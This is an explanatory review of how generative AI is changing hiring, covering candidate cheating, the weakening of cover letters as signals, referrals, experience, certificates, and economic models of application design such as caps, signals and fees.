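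Like the surveys on fake applicants, these figures count employers rather than candidates, and the 155 employers handled about 11,600 applications each. The growth in frequent cheating is better evidence of a change, though employers who have read about AI cheating will also be quicker to suspect it.

Firms that sell detection software report much higher rates. Glider AI repeats a count from one of them, Fabric, whose software flagged 38.5% of candidates in 19,368 interviews. A flag doesn't confirm cheating, and without a false-alarm rate nobody can work out from the flags how many candidates cheated. According to an industry report described by ace.media, fear of AI cheating is out of proportion to how often it happens. The self-reports are imperfect, but they are the only figures here that count candidates without relying on detection software.

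### Supervised tests without AI

An employer that can see a candidate has no help is measuring what the candidate can do alone. The older validity estimates should apply best here, because researchers obtained them under the most similar conditions.

Supervision can also reveal differences that don't show in people's past work. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete with no enforced limits on AI. Yao couldn't see who used AI, so he or she looked for likely traces of it, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections. After ChatGPT's release, users who scored one standard deviation higher on this pattern gained about 18 fewer rating points, roughly 6% of the average gain.

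The pattern had no clear link with slower progress among users who had reached elite contests, which forbid AI and supervise entrants in person. Among recent entrants to one of these contests, a larger shift towards AI-style practice was associated with higher team scores, although the result was borderline (p = 0.055). Yao suggests that some people use AI to help them practise, while others have it solve the problems for them. Their records look alike, but they perform differently on a supervised test. The study shows only associations, and programmers can also solve more problems at the first attempt by picking easier ones.

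A high-school mathematics experiment that Yao describes shows the same problem more directly. Access to ChatGPT raised students' grades on practice work by 48%, but their grades on later exams without AI fell by 17%. An employer who judged these students by their practice work would have badly overestimated what they could do alone.

Whether an employer should care about unaided ability depends on the job. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, reanalysed data from a 2025 study by Chang and colleagues. Their highest estimate of the correlation between people's ability to solve problems alone and with AI was 0.64. Suppose a work sample predicts unaided performance with a validity of 0.33. If it predicts AI-assisted performance only through unaided ability, its validity for a job where everyone uses AI is 0.33 × 0.64, or about 0.21, which is hardly better than an unstructured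 interview. The test is more useful for jobs where people must work without AI or notice when it is wrong.

A live interview over the internet is only partly supervised. The recruiting platform interviewing.io had candidates secretly use ChatGPT in practice coding interviews, and none of the 37 interviewers noticed, according to Inc. Arabia. The interviews had sound but no video, which made the cheating easier to hide. ChatGPT helped less with questions written for a particular job than with standard ones. A Manchester recruiter quoted by Tech Times UK looks for delays, filler phrases and unnatural language, but people who are nervous or speaking a second language do all three without using AI.

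### Exercises that allow AI

If employees will use AI at work, a test that allows AI is a more realistic work sample. It measures what the person and the tool achieve together.

Riedl and Weidmann analysed 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with one of two AI models. People working alone got 55.5% right, compared with 71% for GPT-4o alone and 39% for Llama-3.1-8B alone. After adjustment for question difficulty, working with GPT-4o raised people's scores by 24 percentage points, and working with Llama raised them by 16. People improved even on questions the AI could not solve alone, so they weren't simply copying its answers.

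AI narrowed the gap between the people who were strongest and weakest alone by about 59%, and it changed how people ranked. With a correlation of 0.64 between scores alone and scores with AI, about 28% of people who are above average alone would fall below average with AI. People who were better at working out what the AI knew did better with it but no better alone, so an employer that bans AI from the test would miss this skill.

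A test that allows AI does little to distinguish candidates if the AI does nearly all the work. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a continually updated review of experiments on people working with AI, finds that AI improves people's results by a wide margin when it is better at the task than they are, but not when they are better. When the AI is much better than every candidate, they can all hand in similarly good answers.

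In *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a take-home exercise for engineers that more than 1,000 candidates had completed and in which they could use AI. Under the same time limit, Claude Opus 4 beat most applicants, and Claude Opus 4.5 then matched the best. Anthropic replaced the exercise with unusual programming puzzles that were harder for the model. The new test distinguished between candidates again, but it was less like the job, and work samples are usually thought to predict performance because they resemble the job.

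A test in which the AI is nearly always right can reward candidates for simply accepting its answers. In a second dataset that Riedl and Weidmann examined, 1,621 people received fixed advice from an AI and couldn't question it. Their accuracy rose where the advice was right and fell below that of unaided people where it was wrong. Some people deferred to the advice far more than others. They would score well on a test with few AI errors but do badly in a job where the AI was often wrong. Employers therefore need to include problems the tool gets wrong, give every candidate the same tool, and recheck the test whenever the tool changes.

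### What employers have changed

Some employers have returned to in-person interviews. In June 2025 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on Lex Fridman's podcast that the company would hold at least one interview round in person to make sure candidates knew the fundamentals. Many employers have added extra human interviews, which are a good way to check that a candidate is real. But if these interviews are unstructured, they add little to predictions of performance, because unstructured interviews have a validity of only 0.19.

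Canva, an Australian design software company, took the opposite approach to Google in the same month. It announced that it expects engineering candidates to use AI tools in technical interviews, and replaced textbook problems with broader, less clearly defined ones. Claudia Nuttgens of the recruitment firm AMS says in HRreview's *Fears of AI cheating in hiring ‘overblown’* that her firm is exploring similar exercises with its clients.

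Most British graduate employers have done less. In the Institute of Student Employers' 2025 survey, 30% had no approach to cheating. The most common measures among the rest were written policies (33%) and time limits (29%). Time limits do little to stop candidates from using a tool that answers in seconds, and they penalise slow readers. Hickman suggests asking candidates to explain their thinking aloud as they work, which at least tests whether they understand the answer.

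A paid trial avoids the question of which tools to allow, because the candidate does real work under real conditions. Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, hired this way long before ChatGPT. Schmidt and Hunter's validity estimate for job trials, 0.44, would put them above structured interviews in the newer list, but it goes back to a 1972 technical report on the petroleum industry, and Sackett and colleagues could find no information about how it was derived. Trials also favour people who can take the time off, which many employed candidates can't.

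Employers' complaints are weak evidence that selection has already got worse. More than a third of 144 British employers say graduate hires are not meeting expectations, according to Times Higher Education's *Employers fear graduates lack adaptability as AI reshapes work* (2026). HRreview's *Over half of employers are worried* reports a mismatch between how candidates perform in selection and what they can do once hired. But many of these people studied during lockdowns and had little work experience, which could also explain the mismatch. In Australia, employers' satisfaction with graduates was above 84% on every measure in 2025 and had been rising since ChatGPT appeared, according to Times Higher Education's *Employer satisfaction with graduates still high in age of AI*. None of these surveys compares people hired through different kinds of test.

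### What a good second stage cannot repair

Supervised work samples are expensive, so employers give them to a shortlist. Suppose 300 people apply for one job and a cheap written screen picks 20 of them. Those 20 take a two-hour work sample with a validity of 0.33, and the employer hires whoever does best on it. The "top tenth" are the 30 applicants who would perform best in the job. The table gives the hire's expected performance in standard deviations above the average applicant, assuming normal distributions and unrelated errors at the two stages.

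| First stage | Top-tenth applicants who reach the work sample | Expected hire | Expected hire if the work sample were perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written screen with validity 0.30 | about 5 of 30 | 1.15 | 2.37 |
| Written screen with validity 0.10 | about 3 of 30 | 0.80 | 2.05 |
| Random choice | 2 of 30 | 0.62 | 1.87 |
| None (all 300 take the work sample) | 30 of 30 | 0.95 | 2.88 |

Even the better screen rejects about 25 of the 30 best applicants, who then never take the work sample. After a screen with a validity of 0.10, even a perfect work sample produces a hire 0.83 standard deviations worse than if every applicant had taken it. An unsupervised test used as the first stage causes the same problem. A supervised second stage may expose many of the 12 people who got through with AI, but the honest applicants they displaced have already been rejected.

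If AI cut the validity of written applications from 0.30 to 0.10, the expected hire would fall from 1.15 to 0.80. To make up the loss at the second stage alone, the employer would need a work sample with a validity of about 0.52, close to Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 estimate and far above the current one. Testing all 300 applicants wouldn't make up the loss either, because the employer would have one source of evidence instead of two, and it would take 600 hours of candidates' time instead of 40. Inviting 60 people instead of 20 would raise the expected hire from 0.80 to 0.90 and take another 80 hours of candidates' time, which may be worth it for a job that lasts years.

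## Do employers fall back on referrals, experience and credentials?

Most employers can't afford to give 300 applicants a supervised work sample, so they still choose a shortlist from what they can learn beforehand. If letters no longer help, they can turn to things an applicant can't produce just by writing, such as three years in a job, a degree, a client's rating or a recommendation from someone on the staff. AI can describe any of these attractively, but an employer can check whether the claims are true.

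A recommendation fits Spence's theory well, although the referrer takes the risk rather than the candidate. An employee loses some standing at work by recommending a weak friend, but not by recommending a strong one. That risk is the same even if a chatbot writes the recommendation. The employer still has to check that the applicant is the person being recommended, since the impostor who applied to The Markup had an excellent reference for somebody else.

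As cover letters reveal less about ability, an employer should give more weight to recommendations, even if recommendations haven't improved. Suppose a letter and a recommendation each show a candidate's ability plus some noise, and that ability and both kinds of noise have a variance of 1. The employer's best estimate gives a third of the weight to the letter, a third to the recommendation and a third to the average applicant's ability. If AI raises the variance of the letter's noise to 4, the weight on the recommendation rises to 44% and the weight on the letter falls to 11%. The average squared error rises from 0.33 to 0.44 for candidates with both a letter and a recommendation, and from 0.50 to 0.80 for those with only a letter.

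An employer may even do better to ignore everyone without a recommendation. Suppose 30 of 300 applicants have one, and they are no more able than the rest. The best of 30 scores on average 2.04 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.88 for the best of 300. If the employer can judge written applications with a validity of 0.30, considering only the 30 produces a better hire on average if recommendations raise validity above 0.42. If the validity of written applications falls to 0.10, recommendations only have to raise it above 0.14.

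### What referrals tell an employer

In *The Value of Hiring through Employee Referrals*, Burks, Cowgill and colleagues (2015) used personnel records from nine large firms in trucking, high technology and call centres. Referred applicants were more likely than others to get an offer and to accept it, although the two groups had similar skills. Once hired, referred workers were about as productive as other workers on most measures, but they had fewer accidents in trucking, produced more patents in high technology, and were much less likely to quit. In call centres and trucking, where the researchers could calculate profits, referred workers were more profitable, mainly because they stayed longer and cost less to recruit.

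In *Do Informal Referrals Lead to Better Matches?*, Brown, Setren and Topa (2016) found a similar pattern at one American corporation. Referred candidates were more likely to be hired and stayed longer. They also started on higher pay, but this advantage faded with time. One would expect this if the employer knew more about referred workers at the start and learned about the others by watching them work.

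Referred workers could do better because referrers know something about them that the employer doesn't, because employees' friends differ from other applicants, or because people work better with someone they know. Only the referrer's knowledge would replace what employers used to learn from letters.

Pallais and Sands (2016), in *Why the Referential Treatment*, used three field experiments to distinguish between these explanations, acting as the employer in an online labour market. Referred workers performed better and stayed longer than their visible characteristics predicted, so referrals contained information that those characteristics did not. They did particularly well when they worked directly with the person who had referred them. The researchers found no evidence that referred workers tried harder in order to protect the referrer's reputation or their friendship.

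There is less evidence that referred applicants are more able. *The Facts About Referrals* (Burks, Cowgill and colleagues, 2013), an earlier version of the nine-firm study, compared applicants on cognitive and other abilities that the firms could not observe. Referred and non-referred applicants were similar on these too, though referred applicants scored higher on the firms' own pre-job assessments.

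Referrals predicted performance in the online experiments but made little difference to productivity at most of the nine firms. One reason could be that call centres already test applicants, so a referrer has less to add. Another possible reason is that the nine firms were more likely to hire applicants who had been referred. An employer that trusts referrals will hire some people it would otherwise have rejected, which lowers the average performance of its referred workers. Referrals could therefore still contain useful information even if referred and non-referred workers are equally productive.

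Referral schemes can have benefits unrelated to information about candidates. Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2023) worked with a grocery chain that introduced referral programmes in randomly chosen stores. The programmes cut employee attrition by 15% but produced only a modest number of referrals. Most of the effect came from non-referred workers, who stayed longer in stores with a programme, probably because employees valued having a say in hiring.

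In the same experiment, larger bonuses brought in more referrals, but of lower quality. An employer that stops trusting cover letters and doubles its referral bonus may therefore receive more recommendations but learn less from each one.

### Do employers rely on them more than before?

Employers on Freelancer.com gave more weight to the record of past work as proposals lost value. Employers in ordinary hiring haven't clearly done the same.

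Ashby's data, however, suggest that employers haven't abandoned written applications for their networks. In early 2021, 62% of its customers' jobs went to people who hadn't applied through a careers page or job board, including those whom employees recommended or recruiters approached. By early 2026, that share had fallen to 48%.

This doesn't rule out a shift towards referrals. Technology companies were competing hard for staff in 2021, and recruiters had to approach people who weren't looking for work. As that need faded, these approaches could have fallen while referrals rose, and the combined figure wouldn't show either change. The figures also don't show whether employers now prefer graduates of famous universities, since they record how people applied, not where they studied.

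The remaining evidence that employers are retreating to networks is anecdotal, such as The Markup's switch to its own outreach. A commentary in City Journal, a magazine of the Manhattan Institute think tank, predicts that hiring will split between high-volume hiring run by software and hiring through relationships. The forecast is reasonable, but Ashby's data do not yet support it.

### How noisier applications can shut out newcomers

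*Can Labor Markets Function in the Age of AI?* (2026), by Ashlagi, Johari and other economists and computer scientists at Stanford and Cornell, models the shift towards experience. *AI时代的劳动力市场，还能正常运转吗？* (冷眸, 2026) describes the model in detail on the Chinese site Huxiu.

A firm in the model has one vacancy. It can see whether applicants have experience but not whether they suit the job. To find out, it must pay for a full assessment, and it can't hire anyone without one. It assesses the most promising applicant first and continues until it finds someone suitable or nobody left is worth the expense. Its estimate of an applicant's quality is

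estimate = *k* × quality shown in the application + (1 − *k*) × average quality of applicants with the same experience

The noisier the applications, the smaller *k* becomes and the more the firm relies on the group average.

Suppose quality has a variance of 1 within each group and averages 0.5 among experienced applicants and −0.5 among newcomers. Anyone with a quality above zero suits the job. As before, AI raises the variance of the noise in applications from 1 to 4, which lowers *k* from 0.5 to 0.2. The table shows how likely the firm thinks each of four applicants is to suit the job. The two suitable applicants have a quality of 1, the two unsuitable ones have a quality of −1, and each application happens to show the applicant's quality exactly.

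| Applicant | Firm's estimate before AI | Firm's estimate after AI |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable, experienced | 86% | 75% |
| Suitable, newcomer | 64% | 41% |
| Unsuitable, experienced | 36% | 59% |
| Unsuitable, newcomer | 14% | 25% |

Suitable newcomers lose the most, and this holds generally in the model. Experienced applicants who suit the job lose less because their group's average is high, and unsuitable applicants benefit because their applications no longer reveal that they are unsuitable. This happens even though the firm has no prejudice against newcomers and makes the best use of the evidence it has.

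If a full assessment costs the firm 5 and a suitable hire is worth 10 to it, the firm will assess anyone with at least a 50% chance of being suitable. Before AI, it would assess the suitable newcomer but not the unsuitable experienced applicant. Now it does the reverse. If the job is also worth 5 to the person who gets it, an assessment has a net benefit for the two sides together whenever the chance is above 33%. The newcomer's chance is 41%, but the firm doesn't assess them because it would pay the whole cost and receive only part of the benefit.

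Ashlagi and colleagues also find that, under certain conditions, as applications lose nearly all their information, the firm will almost certainly either assess nobody or assess experienced people and reject every suitable newcomer. They assume that AI makes it more expensive for a firm to identify suitable people. 冷眸 points out that AI could instead make this cheaper, since firms can use it to process applications.

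How much newcomers lose depends heavily on how much better experienced people really are. The invented example puts them a full standard deviation ahead. But Sackett and colleagues estimate that years of experience correlate only 0.07 with later performance, which implies a difference of about 0.11 standard deviations between the more experienced half of applicants and the rest. With a gap that small, the firm would put the suitable newcomer's chance at 57% after AI, and the suitable experienced applicant's at 61%. Both would get past the 50% threshold. (Having no experience at all may matter more than having a few years less of it.)

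Newcomers may therefore be harmed more by employers who overestimate the value of experience than by employers who weigh it correctly. But even a small average difference between the two groups can shut newcomers out if applications reveal nothing about individual applicants. The firm would then put every newcomer's chance at 48% and every experienced applicant's at 52%, so a threshold of 50% would exclude all the newcomers.

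Qian and Yu reach a similar conclusion from different assumptions. When applicants differ enough in their skill at polishing applications, even an employer using the best possible hiring rule chooses almost the same people as one who considers only credentials and work history.

### A cheap test can reopen the door

In Ashlagi and colleagues' model, the firm can help both newcomers and itself by adding an inexpensive test between the application and the full assessment. The test could be a short work sample or a structured first interview. It doesn't have to be very accurate, as long as suitable applicants pass more often than unsuitable ones.

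Suppose suitable applicants pass the test 80% of the time and unsuitable ones 20%. The newcomer with an estimated 41% chance of being suitable has a 45% chance of passing. A pass raises the estimate to 74%, well above the firm's threshold. With the costs above, the test is worth giving if it costs less than about 1.1, roughly a fifth of the cost of a full assessment. If applications contained no information, the firm would start from 31% for every newcomer, and the test would be worth giving only if it cost less than about half that amount.

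The test must also be hard for AI to pass on a candidate's behalf, so an unsupervised online quiz is a poor choice. If AI raised the pass rate of unsuitable applicants from 20% to 70%, a pass would lift the estimated chance that a newcomer is suitable only from 41% to 44%, and the firm would still not give the newcomer the full assessment.

An AI interview is harder to fake, but most applicants in the experiments by Aka and colleagues didn't complete theirs. If many newcomers drop out, a test meant to help them will help only those who finish it.

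### Can a certificate replace a work record?

A newcomer can't quickly gain three years of experience but can take an online course. In *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects*, Stephany, Teutloff and Leone (2026) tested how much certificates in AI skills help candidates. In August and September 2025, they showed pairs of invented CVs to 1,725 people with hiring experience, mostly in Britain and the United States, and asked which candidate they would invite to an interview. The jobs were office assistant, graphic designer and software engineer. Some CVs didn't mention AI, some listed AI skills without proof, and others listed them with a certificate from LinkedIn, a university or a technology company.

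AI skills raised the chance of an invitation by about 8 to 15 percentage points. A certificate usually added little to simply claiming the skill. Recruiters rewarded the claim even though it is easy to make and many applicants in the micro1 experiments had listed skills they couldn't demonstrate. The comparison slightly overstates the value of an unproven claim, because those CVs also described using AI in previous jobs.

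Certificates mattered most for office assistants without a degree. A university certificate raised their chance of an invitation by up to 25 percentage points compared with similar candidates who had no AI skills. This suggests that a short course can partly make up for a missing degree.

The study doesn't show that a course can make up for missing experience, because the younger office assistants in the experiment had three to five years of relevant work experience and the older ones had about as much. It also measured only hypothetical invitations, so it can't show whether certified candidates would do the job better. Microsoft, which sells AI tools, funded the study through its AI Economy Institute.

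Employers seem unsure how to judge candidates' skill with generative AI. *Four Years of GenAI* (2026), a survey of educators and people who hire, reports that 58% of hiring professionals often or always ask candidates about their experience with generative AI, but only 27% were confident that their methods could identify genuine skill. A certificate from a supervised exam might help, but if a chatbot can complete a course's exercises, a certificate from that course has the same weakness as a cover letter, because the candidate may not have done the work.

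AI can also make some work records less useful for judging applicants. *Game theory of academic effort and hiring in the age of AI* (2026) models academics who need publications to get a job. Those of high potential can produce papers with or without AI, while those of medium potential need AI to do so and understand the subject less well as a result. Suppose 20 applicants are of high potential and work without AI, and 80 are of medium potential and use it. Only the first 20 would have had papers before AI, but now all 100 do. If the recruiter adds a test that 75% of people without real understanding fail, 20 of the 80 will pass by luck alongside the 20 of high potential, so only half of those who pass will be of high potential.

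A record of paid employment is a more reliable signal than a portfolio, because a manager saw the person work and could have dismissed them. Job seekers are still often told to build a portfolio.

### Who loses, and did letters treat them fairly?

Newcomers lose a way to show their ability and have little to replace it with. But the weak job market for young people isn't good evidence that this has happened, because AI can also do some of the work that employers used to give them. *Will AI Replace Juniors* (2026) reports a survey in which 31.3% of managers expected AI to reduce their hiring of entry-level staff over the next two years, 5.5% expected an increase, and the other 63% expected no effect. These answers are about how much work there will be for juniors, so they don't show how well employers can judge them.

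Employment figures raise the same difficulty. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen track payroll records for millions of American workers. 冷眸 (2026) reports in *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”* that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen 15% behind that of their peers in less exposed jobs by July 2025, and 19% behind by June 2026. The gap comes mostly from reduced hiring. It narrows when the researchers account for education, and some of it began before generative AI was widespread.

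Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in American graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, compared with either older graduates or young people without degrees. Both findings can be true if graduates who would once have become programmers are taking other jobs. We can't learn much about applications from either finding. Uninformative letters would hurt newcomers wherever employers ask for letters, including in jobs that AI can't do, so comparing jobs more and less exposed to AI would miss much of the harm.

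There is better evidence that employers overlook good people when they rely on the usual credentials. Cowgill's *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* describes a field experiment on white-collar hiring in which candidates chosen by a machine-learning model were 14% more likely to pass their interviews and get an offer. Those hired were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive. The gains came largely from people without referrals, previous experience or a degree from an elite college, whom employers would screen out if they fell back on those three criteria.

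Referrals disadvantage people who don't know anyone at the firm, and working harder on an application doesn't fix that. Suppose two groups are equal in size and ability, but 80% of a firm's employees come from one of them. If every employee recommends the same number of people, all from their own group, 80% of referred candidates will come from that group too. A firm that hires only through referrals will then keep the imbalance indefinitely, even if it treats every candidate it meets fairly. The Cato Institute's *Artificial Intelligence* argues that employers' reliance on four-year degrees also excludes people, because it already locks those without a degree out of growing fields.

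Letters were unfair too, because they rewarded people who wrote fluently, had parents or careers advisers to correct their drafts, and knew what employers like to read. In *Labor market signals*, AI improved the weakest letters most, and Cowgill and colleagues found signs that it helped evaluators recognise experts from non-English-speaking countries. An experienced engineer with poor English may benefit because the letter no longer counts against them and their work record counts for more.

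But fluency was only a small part of what made a letter useful. Employers on Freelancer.com had cared far more about whether the letter addressed their particular job, and a capable newcomer could show that in a few minutes without knowing anyone. Capable newcomers who wrote badly have the least to lose, since letters had never helped them much, but they still need an employer willing to test people with no track record or contacts.

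## Can employers change the rules of applying so that applications carry information again?

Employers settled on asking for a résumé and a letter when writing the letter took hours. They can now ask for something else, limit how many applications people send, charge a fee to apply, or choose among applicants by lottery.

A new application step helps only if it deters a larger share of unsuitable applicants than of suitable ones. Suppose 20 of 100 applicants are suitable, and an employer adds a step that takes two hours. If half of each group drops out, 20% of those left are still suitable, and the 50 who stayed have spent 100 hours without improving the pool. If 15 suitable and 25 unsuitable people stay, they spend 80 hours and the suitable share rises to 37.5%. The recorded interviews that Avery and colleagues tested were closer to the first case, since they deterred about half of the best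 applicants and half of the rest.

### When skill at polishing varies

Qian and Yu study how an employer should treat application materials that applicants can improve without becoming better at the job. Applicants in their model differ in observable quality (credentials and work history), latent quality (everything else that matters for the job) and skill at polishing applications, which is useless in the job. The employer announces a hiring rule, and applicants then decide how much to polish. Qian and Yu judge each rule by the value of the resulting matches minus what applicants spend on polishing.

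Suppose some applicants with similar records have latent quality anywhere from 0 to 10, and an honest application's score equals the applicant's latent quality. Everyone can add points by polishing, but each person has a limit beyond which the job would not be worth the polishing. These limits are spread evenly from 0 upwards and are unrelated to latent quality. The employer sets the pass mark so that half of the applicants pass.

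| Highest polishing limit | Pass mark | Average latent quality of those who pass |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 15 | 5.8 |
| 40 points | 25 | 5.4 |
| 200 points | 105 | 5.1 |

The average for all applicants is 5.0, so by the last row the employer gains almost nothing from the scores and would do about as well choosing on the record alone. Qian and Yu call this "strategic feature collapse".

The damage comes from differences in skill, not from its general level. If AI adds 20 points to everybody's limit, the employer can raise the pass mark from 15 to 35 and accept exactly the same people. But those people have to put in more effort. Suppose the effort of polishing rises with the square of the share of their limit that applicants use. An applicant with a latent quality of 5 and a limit of 20 has to use 10 of those 20 points to reach 15, which takes effort equal to a quarter of the job's value.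 After the change, the same applicant has to use 30 points out of 40, which takes effort equal to 56% of the job's value.

Qian and Yu construct an extreme case in which the effort of polishing applications uses up nearly all the value of the jobs to the people who get them, although the employer would have hired the same people from their records. The employer doesn't bear this burden, so it has no reason to drop the requirement. An employer that no longer learns anything from cover letters could save applicants a lot of work by not asking for them.

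### A second route for people with weaker records

Choosing on records alone excludes capable people whose records are thin. Qian and Yu propose two tracks to remedy this. People with strong records get in without writing anything. Some of those the employer would otherwise reject can submit a report, and they get in if it scores high enough. This scheme requires no new assessment, unlike the inexpensive test that Ashlagi and colleagues propose.

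Employers can set the pass mark so high that polishing alone can't reach it. If polishing adds at most 20 points, nobody with a latent quality below 6 can score 26. An applicant with a latent quality of 10 passes if they can add at least 16 points, as one in five can. Only 4% of the group pass, but their average latent quality is 8.7.

If the highest limit rises to 40, the pass mark must rise to 46, and only 2% pass, half as many as before, though they are just as good. In general, the gain from the second track is inversely proportional to the spread of polishing skill. In one of Qian and Yu's examples, hiring on records alone has a social value of 1.375, and the best use of reports adds about 0.01 divided by the spread. With a spread of 10, reports add less than 0.1% to that value.

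Even that small gain requires some applicants whose polishing skill is close to the maximum for people with similar records and whose latent quality is valuable enough to justify what they spend. In the example, everyone who passes spends at least 64% of what the job is worth to them. If polishing skill has no maximum, the second track gains nothing on this scale.

This design is hard to apply because the employer has to know the maximum quite precisely. If it sets the pass mark at 26 but the best polishers can add 24 points, 13% of the group pass and their average latent quality falls to 7.3. If they can add only 16, nobody passes. Each new AI model could change the maximum, and employers have no obvious way to measure it. They can still copy the general design by making the letter optional and reading it only when they can't decide from the record.

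All of this model's results also depend on polishing skill being unrelated to latent quality among people with similar records. If the ablest people were also the best at polishing, they would still get the highest scores, however much polishing skill varied. Scores would lose their value sooner if the weakest people gained most from AI. Qian and Yu point out that some studies found larger gains for weaker writers, but those studies don't test the assumption directly. The closest test is probably *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, where ChatGPT helped experts more than non-experts only among writers from non-English-speaking countries. An employer whose applicants mostly write in a second language may therefore have less reason to give up on letters.

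### Promising to rely on letters less

The idea behind this model predates ChatGPT. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) describes people who differ in how they would act if nobody were judging them and in how easily they can improve on that. As more depends on the judgement, their actions reveal more about their skill at gaming it and less about what the judge wants to know. Letting more observers see the same actions can also make those actions less informative to the existing observers. A public profile that every employer reads might have this problem, because candidates have more reason to polish it.

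In a later paper, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019), the two economists work out how much weight a decision-maker should give to such evidence. In hiring terms, their model is

score = quality + weight × gaming ability

where the weight is how strongly the employer's decision depends on the score. The more weight employers give to letters, the more applicants polish them, and the more the differences between letters reflect polishing.

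Suppose quality and gaming ability both have a variance of 1 and are unrelated. An employer that trusted letters before applicants began polishing them, and so gives them a weight of 1, has an average squared error of 1, the same as if it ignored them. If it keeps adjusting the weight to fit the letters it receives, the weight settles at 0.68 and the error at 0.32. If it instead announced a weight of 0.59 and kept to it, applicants would polish less and the error would fall to 0.29.

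Keeping to the announced weight is difficult, because once applicants have responded, the best weight for their letters is 0.74. If an employer switches to that weight, the next applicants won't believe its announcement. It could make the promise more credible by publishing its scoring scheme, for example with a maximum of 10 points out of 100 for the letter.

This works only for an employer important enough that applicants write with its rules in mind. Someone who sends similar letters to 200 companies won't polish them less because one company gives polish less weight. Frankel and Kartik therefore treat the weight of 0.68 as a prediction for a competitive market, and suggest that improving on it could take government intervention or an agreement among competitors.

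In Frankel and Kartik's model, the best weight on the score also falls towards zero as gaming ability varies more. If the standard deviation of gaming ability is ten times that of quality, the best weight is about 0.16. Frankel and Kartik consider only rules that are linear in the score. Qian and Yu extended the result to all rules, including those that are partly random.

### What simpler rules reveal

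Employers and job sites have simpler rules to choose from, and each one gives employers a different kind of information.

| Rule | What applying uses up | What an application shows |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on applications | One of a limited number of applications | The applicant thinks this job is one of their better prospects |
| A few signals of interest | The chance to signal to another employer | The applicant would probably accept an offer |
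| Fee | Money | The chance of the job is worth the price to the applicant |
| Early closing | Time spent watching for vacancies | The applicant, or their software, was quick |
| Lottery among qualified applicants | Nothing extra | The applicant meets the stated requirements |

Caps, signals and fees can reveal ability only indirectly, when applicants know where they are likely to succeed and avoid applying elsewhere.

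### Caps on applications

Capping the number of applications each job seeker can send is the most direct remedy for congestion. If the cap halves the number everyone sends, employers can read twice the share of them, so each person has as many applications read as before while writing half as many. Job seekers will also tend to skip the jobs that suit them least, which makes the remaining applications better evidence of interest.

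A job site can limit how many jobs each person applies for, but a single employer can't, because it controls only the applications it receives. Freelancer.com has such a limit, yet tailoring a proposal to the job still stopped predicting good work there. A limit gives people a reason to choose jobs carefully, but it doesn't help employers tell who wrote a proposal.

Application caps are hardest on people with poor odds. Someone with a 10% chance of success per application needs about seven applications for an even chance of getting a job, and someone with a 2% chance needs about 34. With a limit of six a month, the first person would need just over a month and the second nearly six. The second person may be less suitable, but may also be a newcomer or someone employers tend to discriminate against.

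A cap also has to be low enough to affect most people. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, limited each author to five submissions for its 2027 meeting to discourage a flood of AI-assisted papers. Its public list still showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, up from about 800 before. A limit of five restrains only the most prolific authors. It could also hurt students whose adviser co-authors many papers, according to Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026).

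### A few signals of interest

The market for new economics PhDs has the longest-running scheme of this kind. From 2006 to 2008, the average candidate applied to about 80 employers, so an application was weak evidence of interest. Since 2006, candidates have been able to signal interest privately to a few employers through the American Economic Association. The limit is two, according to the association's *Signaling for Interviews in the Economics Job Market*. Alvin Roth, who chaired the committee behind the scheme, wrote in an email to the economist Greg Mankiw that it was meant to reduce congestion in the January interviews (published in Mankiw 2006).

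A candidate who uses AI to write 80 enthusiastic letters still has only two signals to send. Sending one to a department means not sending it to another, and rich and poor candidates make the same sacrifice. A missing signal also does a candidate little harm, whereas a missing cover letter makes an applicant stand out. A given candidate sends no signal to 78 of the 80 employers, so those employers can't conclude much from its absence.

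The signal is useful because employers waste interviews on people who would turn down an offer. Suppose a department values one candidate at 10 and another at 8, but the first has a 10% chance of accepting an offer and the second has a 50% chance. An offer to the first is worth 1 on average, and an offer to the second is worth 4.

This also explains where signals seemed to work. The committee (Roth, Cawley and colleagues) advised candidates that signals seemed to raise the chance of an interview at departments ranked similarly to, or lower than, those that would have interviewed them anyway. Signals to other departments were mostly wasted. Lower-ranked departments have reason to doubt that a candidate would accept an offer, whereas highly ranked ones already assume that most would. The evidence is only suggestive, because candidates chose where to send their signals.

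Signals work only if employers pay attention to them, and some employers have said publicly that they do. The blog post *signaling by candidates and advertising* (2010) quotes an advertisement in which University College London promised "particular attention" to candidates who had signalled.

In the United States, new doctors applying for residencies (their first posts as specialists in training) can also send signals. Some specialties allow only a few, as economics does, so applicants use them to mark their favourite programmes. Others allow many. If an applicant can send 30 signals and a programme doesn't receive one, it can reasonably conclude that the applicant isn't very interested, so the signals act as a soft cap on applications.

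Candidates can also show interest by giving up their time. In Knowledge at Wharton, Kessler suggests taking an employee for coffee, or offering to interview in person when others use video. A chatbot can't do either. But both are much easier for someone who lives nearby and has free afternoons than for someone with a job in another city, and coffee with an employee again favours people with contacts.

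### Fees and credits

The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *can costly signals fix hiring* describes two experiments with paid signals on hiring platforms. One attached a cost to a worker's bid for a particular job, and the other let workers rent a weekly badge showing that they were available. In the badge experiment, employers signed about 2.6% more contracts than the control group, and renting the badge raised a worker's chance of an invitation by about 4.8% each time an employer saw them. Employers took the badge as a sign that the worker was available rather than desperate.

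These are small gains, and they concern contracts, not the quality of the work. Some of the extra contracts might otherwise have gone to employers in the control group, if both groups were competing for the same workers. Two years later, when every worker on the platform could rent the badge, those who did got about 50% more invitations than those who didn't. That comparison is much weaker evidence, since workers who pay for a badge probably differ from the rest in other ways.

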